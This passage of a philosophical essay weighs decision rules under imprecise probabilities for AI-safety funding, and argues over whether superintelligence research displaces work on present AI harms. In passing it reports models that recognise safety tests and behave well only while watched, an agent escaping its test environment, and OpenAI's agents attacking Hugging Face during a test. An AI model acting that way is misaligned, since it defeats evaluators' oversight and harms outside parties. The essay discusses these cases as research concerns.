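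- **Γ-maximax** judges each option by its best expected result. These are losses of 1.99 and 1, so she should keep her money.
- **Maximality** rejects an option only if some other option is better on every probability in the range. Neither is, so she may do either.
- **E-admissibility** permits any option that is best on at least one probability in the range, and here too she may do either.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues note in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that Γ-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all reject an option if another has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. If the donor could narrow her range to 0.15–0.3, all three rules would require her to fund the research.

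Γ-maximin always lets her decide, but it uses only one end of the range. If she learned that p was at least 0.09 instead of 0.001, her decision would stay the same, but lowering the top of the range from 0.3 to 0.09 would reverse it. For superintelligence scenarios, the top of the range may well be the number with the least support.

The rule can also recommend an option that isn't best under any probability. Troffaes imagines a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28 and 70 per cent, and several bets on it, including these four.

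| Bet | Pays on heads | Pays on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads bet | 4 | 0 |
| Tails bet | 0 | 4 |
| Mixed bet | 3 | 2 |
| Safe bet | 2.35 | 2.35 |

Γ-maximin selects the safe bet because the mixed bet's worst expected payment is 0.28 × 3 + 0.72 × 2 = 2.28, less than the safe bet guarantees. But a player who chooses at random, with a 20 per cent chance of taking the tails bet and an 80 per cent chance of taking the mixed bet, can expect 2.40 whichever way the coin lands. Maximality also permits the safe bet, but E-admissibility excludes it. Troffaes counts this in favour of E-admissibility, though he thinks the right rule depends on what the decision maker wants from it.

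*What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents maximality as a natural extension of expected value. But maximality permits too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* illustrates this with two bets, offered one after the other, on a coin of completely unknown bias. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Maximality lets a player refuse each bet, but if she refuses both, she gives up the certain profit of 5 she would make by taking both.

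A donor could make the same mistake. She might reject one grant because it helps only if superintelligence comes soon, and then reject another because it helps only if superintelligence comes late. If the two grants together would do more good than they cost in either case, she should have considered them together.

The philosopher Adam Elga, who made such cases well known, concluded that rational credences must be precise, though he saw the appeal of the opposite view. *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nobody has an obvious basis for giving any particular probability that the next object is toothpaste. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some decision rules for imprecise credences do forbid refusing both bets, as Elga later acknowledged, and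 even if none did, that would be a problem about how to choose, not what to believe.

Someone also has to pick the ends of a range, and 0.001 and 0.3 are no better supported than a single estimate might be. Anthony DiGiovanni, who defends suspending judgement in such cases, thinks a single credence is still more arbitrary, because it favours some ways of weighing the considerations over others for no reason. He seems right about belief, but his argument doesn't help a donor whose decision depends on whether the top of the range is 0.3 or 0.09. Seamus Bradley, who applied imprecise probabilities to climate policy, reached largely negative conclusions about making decisions under such severe uncertainty.

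### Precaution

Γ-maximin resembles the precautionary principle of environmental law. The best-known version, in the Rio Declaration adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out a bad excuse for inaction, but it doesn't settle how much to spend. Judging whether a measure is cost-effective also requires the calculation that someone with no probability couldn't do.

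Stronger versions of the precautionary principle forbid an activity until its supporters prove that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that these versions forbid everything, because inaction has dangers too. For example, they would forbid building a superintelligence because it might kill everyone, and they would also forbid banning it because a ban might leave people to die of diseases that a superintelligence could cure.

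The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limited the principle to avoid this. In "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), drawing on Rawls, he recommends concentrating on the worst outcome only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and can't accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. He adds that the outcomes must be realistic. A research programme that costs a small part of a rich country's budget probably meets the condition about gains, since few people would miss the money. A ban on superintelligence meets it less clearly, because a dying patient might care very much about the gains. The two sides also disagree about whether the catastrophe is a realistic outcome, which is their central dispute.

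Precaution also gives no reason to concentrate on superintelligence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), using the book by Yudkowsky and Soares as a test case, argues that a decision maker who wants to reduce existential risk should first justify framing the choice around loss of control of a superintelligence, rather than around people using AI to make biological weapons or the slow weakening of institutions.

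Being cautious about each danger separately can be wasteful. Suppose there are ten dangers like the one in the donor's example. Each has a probability between 0.001 and 0.3, each would destroy humanity, so that at most one of them can happen, and each has its own research programme at a cost of 1. Taken separately, every programme passes the Γ-maximin test. But the ten probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so all the programmes together save at most

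0.01 × 1 × 1,000 = 10

which is what they cost. The donor would at best break even by funding all ten, and anyone who invokes precaution for one of them has to explain why it deserves the money more than the others.

### When the research might backfire

The example so far assumed that the donor's research would lower the risk. Suppose instead she thinks it could do anything from lowering the probability of catastrophe by 1% of its value to raising it by 0.5% of its value. In the worst case, with p at 0.3, her expected loss from funding the research is 300 × 1.005 + 1 = 302.5, compared with 300 if she does nothing. Γ-maximin favoured the research before but now favours doing nothing, so a small doubt about whether a precaution helps can reverse the argument for taking it.

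The doubt is reasonable, because safety researchers helped develop the technique of training language models on human ratings of their answers, which also made chatbots good enough to sell. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne quote a warning that safety and general capabilities are often hard to separate. They also present an argument that safety measures are dangerous even if they work.

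They compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because the chalk can't prevent the fall and will only make it happen higher up. The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result will be.
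3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, in expectation, by the time it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne don't extend this to sterilising surgical instruments, since clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time. They discuss three kinds of reply. Optimists deny premise 1 and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Mitigators deny premise 2 and want to limit the damage from a failure, as a net does for a climber. Holists think it's a mistake to focus on the first failure, because people may learn from it or because AI does enough good in the meantime to compensate.

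Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue against the optimists that near-perfect safety needs fine control, while destruction doesn't. They add that even if safety and danger stay evenly matched on average, danger will sometimes be ahead, and the later this happens, the more damage it will do. These are good reasons to doubt that safety can be perfect forever. But the argument works only if premise 3 is also true of the particular measure. That premise is much more plausible for a technique that leads customers to trust AI with more tasks than for a study of whether models deceive their testers, since such a study might persuade a government to stop a dangerous project. A donor worried about backfiring can prefer work like the second.

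Someone choosing research priorities can't trace all the consequences of her choice. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about consequences. Helping an old lady across the road might somehow lead to the birth of a dictator in the next century, but so might not helping her, and there is no reason to think either is more likely. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and argues that people may treat such possibilities as cancelling out. Cluelessness is complex when there are real reasons on both sides that don't match each other and that nobody knows how to weigh. Safety research seems to be a complex case, because the reasons to think it will prevent a catastrophe are quite different from the reasons to think it will speed up dangerous AI, so they don't cancel by symmetry.

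The philosopher Andreas Mogensen combined complex cluelessness with maximality in "Maximal Cluelessness". The indirect effects of giving to a charity are enormous and impossible to foresee, so which of two charities does more good depends on which reasonable probabilities are used. Maximality then permits giving to either, which leaves the usual rankings of charities without support. This affects both sides of the dispute, since bednets also have unknown effects on the far future. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* objects that similar reasoning would leave people clueless about what is in their own interest, and that a person's average estimate will surely differ from one problem to another.

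Someone who is clueless about an action's total effects can still have reasons for or against it. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* observes that nobody has to work out the long-run consequences to know not to kick puppies. If a donor can't base her choice on the far future, she can base it on the effects she can foresee, such as those on the lives of people alive today.

Kruus (2025), in the preprint *Axiological Cluelessness*, reaches a similar conclusion from ignorance about whether the far future will be good or bad. Kruus cites Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of expert political forecasts declined towards chance within about five years, while the argument from astronomical stakes assumes that people will have good lives for up to billions of years. If we know nothing about the value of that future, and good and bad possibilities balance, then saving it has an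 expected value of about zero, and reducing existential risk becomes less cost-effective than certain health charities. But this argument assumes simple cluelessness. If the reasons for hope and for pessimism are complex, the expected value is instead a range from very bad to very good, and maximality permits either the health charity or the safety research.

### Paying to find out

Weirich, in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, observes that reflection can't make up for missing information, so an imprecise probability may stay imprecise until new evidence arrives. This suggests seeking that evidence. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* draws a similar lesson from "deep agnosticism" about where the risk comes from. It recommends understanding the technology as deeply as possible, along with peace, the rule of law and governments that can respond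 sensibly to surprises.

The value of information is how much better a person can expect to choose after learning something than before. Suppose a government is considering a large safety programme that costs 50 and would halve the probability of a catastrophe, which would again mean a loss of 1,000. There are two theories about the danger:

- On the alarming theory, the probability is 0.3. The programme saves 150, a net gain of 100.
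- On the reassuring theory, the probability is 0.001. The programme saves 0.5, a net loss of 49.5.

The programme is worth running if the government's credence in the alarming theory is above about 33 per cent. But the government's advisers can say only that this credence should be between 5 and 95 per cent, so under maximality, the government may either run the programme or drop it.

Now suppose a study costing 1 would establish which theory is right before the government decides. Let q be the credence in the alarming theory. Compared with dropping the programme, doing the study first has an expected gain of

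100q − 1

which is at least 4, since q is at least 0.05. Compared with starting the programme at once, the study saves the government from wasting 49.5 if the reassuring theory is right, an expected gain of

49.5 × (1 − q) − 1

which is at least about 1.5. The study is therefore better than either alternative on every credence in the range. Even maximality, which left the programme optional, requires the government to do the study first. Someone who suspends judgement can thus have a decisive reason for research without having one for the policy that the research is about.

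A study that might fail is less valuable. If this one had a one in five chance of producing an answer, and q were 0.95, it would save an expected 0.5 compared with starting the programme at once, which is less than the study costs. The answer also has to come before the decision is due, and *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* uses the term "epistemic access" for having a way to evaluate a claim by then. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) predicts that much of the present ignorance will last as long as developers build AI in the current way, because observing a model in a laboratory can't show for certain how it will behave elsewhere. But it argues that people can reduce the uncertainty by tracing, step by step, how a hazard could lead to harm and estimating how likely each scenario is.

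A person also needs some opinion to start with. If her credence covers the whole range from 0 to 1, no evidence can narrow it, because a probability of 0 stays at 0, a probability of 1 stays at 1, and the values between them still fill the gap. In *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, Rinard gives this failure to learn as a reason to reject such credences, even for someone with no evidence. Evidence can change a slightly narrower range. Suppose the donor whose range was 0.001 to 0.3 learns something that is ten times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. The top of her range falls from 0.3 to about 0.04. The research was worth funding only above 0.1, so she now knows not to fund it. Someone who wants suspended judgement to support further inquiry therefore can't suspend it so completely that no result would matter.

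I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, also proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation if the person deciding has precise credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an exception for imprecise credences, called dilation. Suppose a woman knows nothing about whether a claim is true. A friend writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side, and paints over the marks that show which side is heads. The coin lands with the claim facing up, so it has landed heads if and only if the claim is true. The woman's credence in heads was exactly one-half before she looked, and now it is as vague as her opinion of the claim.

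Safety tests can have the same effect, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only while being tested. An evaluator who has no idea whether the model recognises tests may be less sure of its safety after a perfect score than before. She should therefore put effort into finding out whether it recognises them before she runs the safety test.

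## Whether work on superintelligence displaces other research on AI

An evaluator who spends a month studying whether a model recognises safety tests can't spend that month checking whether a hiring program discriminates against women. Any choice of priorities leaves some work undone. Some critics think prioritising superintelligence sacrifices too much, because the harms that go unstudied are happening now.

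### The distraction argument

Swoboda and colleagues report that Timnit Gebru sees talk of extinction as a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI companies. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks it very unlikely that AI will destroy humanity, and says that focusing on the idea "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers an editorial in *Nature* that called stories about existential risk fearmongering and asked for discussion of "actual risks" instead. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords also warned policymakers not to let apocalyptic fears distract them from cyberattacks and disinformation, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

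Applied to research priorities, the argument runs:

1. The money, talent and attention available for studying AI's harms are limited.
2. Superintelligence scenarios draw part of them away from harms that AI already does.
3. The work that loses out would have done more good than the work that replaces it.
4. So the scenarios should not set the research agenda.

The objection that work on superintelligence displaces other AI research assumes that the displaced work would have done more good, though critics seldom say so outright. When a hospital moves nurses from the eye clinic to intensive care, the eye clinic loses out, but whether the move is a mistake depends on how ill the patients are. Häggström makes a similar point about Meredith Whittaker, who works on AI ethics and calls existential risk from AI a "ghost story". If she is right, there is a strong case for moving the money elsewhere,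 but if the danger is real, it would be wrong to silence the people working on it. Someone who suspends judgement on the scenario therefore can't assume that work on superintelligence is less valuable.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a version about public debate instead of research budgets. In it, talk of existential risk has four effects, and anything with these effects distracts from real harms. They ask of each effect whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone:

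- **More hype and investment.** Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Some of the extra money could also go to present harms.
- **Executives dominate the policy debate and call for self-regulation.** Executives in tobacco and energy have done this for a long time, usually by playing dangers down.
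- **Companies steer the discussion towards the future.** Google's chief executive publicly called biased pictures from the company's image generator unacceptable and took the feature offline. A company that frightened legislators about the future would also probably get more regulation.
- **Politicians legislate for future systems.** Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill on catastrophic risks and signed several on deepfakes.

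They conclude that the claims are largely unsupported but accept that some distraction is possible. For example, removing biased material from training data may help people now but do nothing about a superintelligence.

Their evidence about legislation is ambiguous. They cite President Biden's executive order on AI as proof that politicians still cared about bias and fraud. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, cites the same order as proof of the opposite, because it mentioned discrimination and labour but placed its most forceful obligations on developers of the largest models. Both descriptions are accurate. A law can list present harms and keep its enforceable duties for future ones, so the topics it mentions don't show which of them got the attention. O'Sullivan also thinks the displacement happens partly in universities, where young researchers see that money and prestige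 lie with superintelligence and plan their careers accordingly. The reconstruction doesn't cover grants or careers.

### What people worry about

If stories about extinction crowd out concern for present harms, people should worry less about bias or job losses just after reading such stories. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines and opening lines about existential risks from AI, another read five about immediate harms, another read five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same for every group.

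Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter. The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so some results would look significant by chance. The last column adjusts for this.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Significant after correction |
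|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Just short |
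| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

Only the fall of 0.42 points in May suggests distraction. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger June experiment found a slight change in the other direction. Participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm. The paper's title is slightly stronger than these mixed results justify, but the results do not consistently support the distraction argument. Häggström reports an earlier experiment by Friedrich in which people became more willing to support work on AI ethics after reading about AI safety.

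These experiments measured attitudes, and a person can rate every danger at 10, but a foundation with $10 million can't give the full amount to each. The participants also read five headlines once, whereas officials and programme managers have heard about superintelligence for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple distraction effect in individuals but doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

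### Following the money

Häggström describes two ways that more funding for AI safety could affect funding for AI ethics. Suppose foundations spend €60 million a year on ethics and €40 million on safety, and safety funding then rises to €70 million. If the total is fixed at €100 million, ethics funding falls to €30 million. But the publicity around safety might convince donors that AI in general needs more study. If the total then grows to €140 million, ethics gets €70 million, which is more than before. Ethics funding rises whenever the total grows by more than safety funding does.

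Häggström, who places himself mainly on the safety side, cites a 2023 study by Grunewald that supports the second possibility. Grunewald looked at signs of attention and funding after the open letters on AI risk that spring, and found that AI ethics had gained substantially by the end of the year. However, ChatGPT had drawn attention to everything connected with AI, so ethics might have grown without the letters. Growth also doesn't rule out displacement. Suppose funding for ethics rose from €60 million to €70 million, but would have reached €80 million without competition from safety. Safety would then have displaced €10 million of ethics work. Nobody can observe how much ethics would have gained that year without the letters.

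Recent figures for AI safety funding cover individual funders. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Longview, which advises large donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice as much as the year before. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave about $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, and the bulletin's compiler doesn't know how much of the unpublished part went to AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $34 million to AI, 86 per cent of its total, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, whose author sorted 89 organisations by looking briefly at their websites. Even if all of Coefficient's billion had gone to AI safety, the three together would have spent about $1.1 billion, less than half a per cent of the $250 billion a year that El Louadi projects for AI research and development.

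The comparison leaves out companies' and governments' own spending on safety. It also can't show whether safety has displaced ethics, because that would require comparable figures for work on bias, labour and surveillance, much of which is spread across ordinary grants in law, sociology and computer science. The answer also depends on what counts as safety research. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) would include any research that aims to reduce harm from AI. By that definition, a study of biased hiring software would be safety research, and most of the supposed competition would take place within one field.

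Working out what a grant displaced requires knowing where the money would have gone otherwise. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's next largest cause was preventing biological disasters, with 7 per cent, so a similar donor who lost interest in superintelligence might well turn to pandemics rather than algorithmic bias. The same applies to people's careers. Adam, the graduate in Greaves and MacAskill's example, was choosing between AI safety and development economics. Choosing AI safety may take him away from helping the world's poor, but it does not take him away from AI ethics.

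### Who decides what is worth studying

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of AI at the University of California, Los Angeles, believes that stories about AI help determine what research governments fund, according to UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*. She and her co-authors examined where the AI safety community gets its ideas in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. An epistemic culture is the set of habits and institutions through which a group produces knowledge and decides what to accept as knowledge. They trace how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together, and describe four ways in which these ideas develop and spread:

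- career advice and online forums
- forecasts about AI
- research papers
- competitions with cash prizes

All four can influence what people work on. A student might find a career guide that recommends AI safety, read forecasts by people who already believe in the danger, and win a prize from judges who share that belief. Nobody who doubts the scenario has to approve the work at any stage. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* adds that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world, and so escaped some of academia's burdens but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

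The obvious remedy is outside review, which would help whether or not the scenario is right. But the study describes how beliefs spread, and true beliefs can also spread through forums and prizes. If Bostrom was right that conventional funders neglect subjects like superintelligence, one would also expect to see a separate community with its own money.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) criticises a different agenda, the effort to build artificial general intelligence. It identifies six traps that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and argues that talk of general intelligence makes all of them worse. People use the term as if they agreed on its meaning when they don't. The vagueness also leads to bad experiments, because almost any result can count as progress towards an undefined goal. Definitions of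 the term also contain value judgements presented as technical. OpenAI's, for instance, refers to outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", which leaves out unpaid work such as caring for a relative.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' best historical argument is about the "goal lottery", in which researchers adopt a goal because of luck or incentives rather than its merits. For decades the field neglected deep learning, the technique behind today's models, while industry bet on expert systems, which apply hand-written rules. They see this history as a warning against relying on a single approach, and they want researchers to pursue many specific goals and involve more disciplines in choosing them.

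The lesson supports varied research, including unfashionable work on superintelligence as well as alternatives to large language models. It doesn't support cutting safety research for the sake of variety. People who fear superintelligence should welcome much of this criticism, because researchers who stopped aiming at general intelligence would be less likely to build something they couldn't control. Yudkowsky and Soares have more reason to oppose the pursuit of general intelligence than someone who only finds the goal vague.

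O'Sullivan writes that developing general intelligence takes resources from other approaches to AI. This is more plausible than the claim that safety research takes resources from ethics, because the sums spent on development are hundreds of times larger than those spent on safety. But it is a complaint about the companies building AI, and moving $1 billion from safety to ethics would barely change how they spend the other $249 billion.

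### Company interests and trust

O'Sullivan also argues that stories about superintelligence serve the companies that tell them. By warning of a catastrophe, executives present themselves as the only people responsible enough to build the technology, which justifies huge investments and makes ordinary regulation look trivial. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, explains why such stories last. Hype about a product ends in disappointment if the product fails, but a promise to transform civilisation at an undefined date can't fail yet, so it can keep attracting money. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, adds that the academic study of existential risk became prominent with funding from the technology industry.

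The usual reply is that motives don't decide whether a claim is true. This is correct, so nobody can refute the case for danger by finding out who profits from it. The same applies to the distraction argument. Nick Clegg was Meta's president of global affairs when he said that current problems with AI deserve our full attention. His job gave him reasons to play down fears about what Meta was building, but those reasons don't make the argument weaker.

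Motives do matter when people believe a claim because of who makes it. Suppose a woman gives the danger a 10 per cent chance of being real, and then hears a chief executive warn of it. She thinks he would probably say this anyway, with a chance of 80 per cent if the danger is real and 60 per cent if it isn't. Her credence should rise only to

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 13 per cent

Now suppose an employee gives up his valuable shares to give the same warning. She puts the chance of that at 30 per cent if the danger is real and 10 per cent if it isn't, so her credence in the danger should rise from 10 to 25 per cent. His warning is stronger evidence because he gave up money to give it, though an honest person can still be mistaken. Salvaggio (2025), a sceptic, also separates honesty from accuracy in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*. He describes people in the AI risk community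 as well-meaning experts, not frauds, but finds their evidence flimsy.

Readers have to trust a source more when they can't check its claims. One of Swoboda's co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development, but anyone can check the premises of their argument for mistakes. Outsiders can't, however, verify Anthropic's claim that AI does 26 per cent of the company's research with little supervision. Anthropic has an interest in appearing advanced, which is a good reason to want an independent audit of that figure.

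Financial interests may also affect which safety research gets done. According to The Next Web, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, estimates that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares. Coefficient funds Redwood Research, one of the groups that investigated OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face. If more of this funding came to depend on the value of AI companies, researchers might hesitate to recommend a halt that would reduce it. Coefficient seems aware of the problem. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, describes an arrangement that directs some of Coefficient's equity to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that the funder's AI policy grants stay free of any financial interest in the companies affected.

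Salvaggio wants researchers to set priorities by working out which harms are most likely. This corrects for the influence of vivid stories but ignores how bad each harm would be. He warns, more convincingly, that describing today's models as almost superhuman leads people to trust fragile systems with work the systems can't do.

### Five kinds of research compared

The positions differ more about the scenario than about research programmes. The table ranks types of work from 1, which a position gives the most reason to fund, to 5, which it gives the least. These rankings are inferences from each position's premises, and people who hold the same position could disagree about adjacent ranks.

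| Research | Astronomical stakes | Substantial risk | Opposed to fanaticism | Suspended judgement | Sceptical of the scenario | Present harms first | Depends on the scenario? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | No |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | Partly |
| Incident reporting | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | No |
| Bias and labour | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | No |
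| Theory about superintelligence alone | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Yes |

Interpretability research tries to work out how a model arrives at its answers. Someone who fears a treacherous turn values it because it might expose the deception. A sceptic can value it because a bank should know why its model turned down a loan. An opponent of fanaticism may rank it lower because nobody knows whether it will ever work well enough on the largest models. Altmeyer and colleagues' experiment with sentences about birds illustrates that a tool can seem to detect understanding where there is none.

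Testing AI models for dangerous abilities is the top priority for people who think the risk from superintelligence is substantial, because they need warnings soon. It is also the top priority for people who suspend judgement, because the results could help them decide. It would have some value even if superintelligence never arrived, since criminals can use a model that is good at breaking into computers. Critics who put present harms first could reasonably object that companies choose which abilities to test and may never test whether a model helps employers underpay people. Testing also carries its own risks. During one test, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

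**Incident reporting** ranks first or second on four of the six positions because it helps people find out what AI does. The same system could record a wrongful arrest caused by face recognition and an agent that escaped from its test environment. It ranks lower under astronomical stakes because of the worry that the first serious incident with a superintelligence might leave no chance to recover. Shared support doesn't remove the conflict over attention. If the reporting form covers only deaths and loss of control, the data will omit a woman rejected by a hiring program, and the distraction argument will hold for that form.

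**Research on bias and labour** includes the work that Gebru and O'Sullivan want to protect, such as studies of warehouses where software directs every movement. It ranks last for anyone who counts only direct effects on extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms AI already does to politics and society can also make other existential risks worse. For example, a public that no longer believes official warnings may respond badly to a pandemic. This gives such a person a reason to rank the research higher, but the paper only describes possible mechanisms and leaves estimates of their size to later work, so the research might move up one place or several. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds another reason, because studying who gains power when machines replace workers bears directly on whether a small group could take permanent control.

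These four programmes leave room for cooperation. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, blame the feud between "doomers" and "ethicists" for holding back AI governance, and urge both camps to pursue the policies they share. Incident reporting is a natural place to start. But people who agree that something is worthwhile may still disagree about how much to spend on it. Two people who put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent and at one in a million can both support interpretability and still disagree about nearly all of the budget.

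**Theory about superintelligence alone** includes, for example, proofs about how an ideal reasoner would treat its own off switch. People who argue from astronomical stakes rank it first because they expect other funders to neglect it. Those who expect superintelligence within a few years rank it lower because they doubt that theory will be ready in time. It would lose nearly all its value if nobody could ever build a superintelligent system. Someone who suspends judgement ranks it last but still sees some value in it, because testers need ideas about what a deceptive system might do before they can look for that behaviour. Even O'Sullivan, who compares this literature to medieval theology, accepts that it clarified questions about control that later informed more practical work. It also requires little money beyond salaries, so a funder could support a few theorists without taking much from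 research on hiring software.
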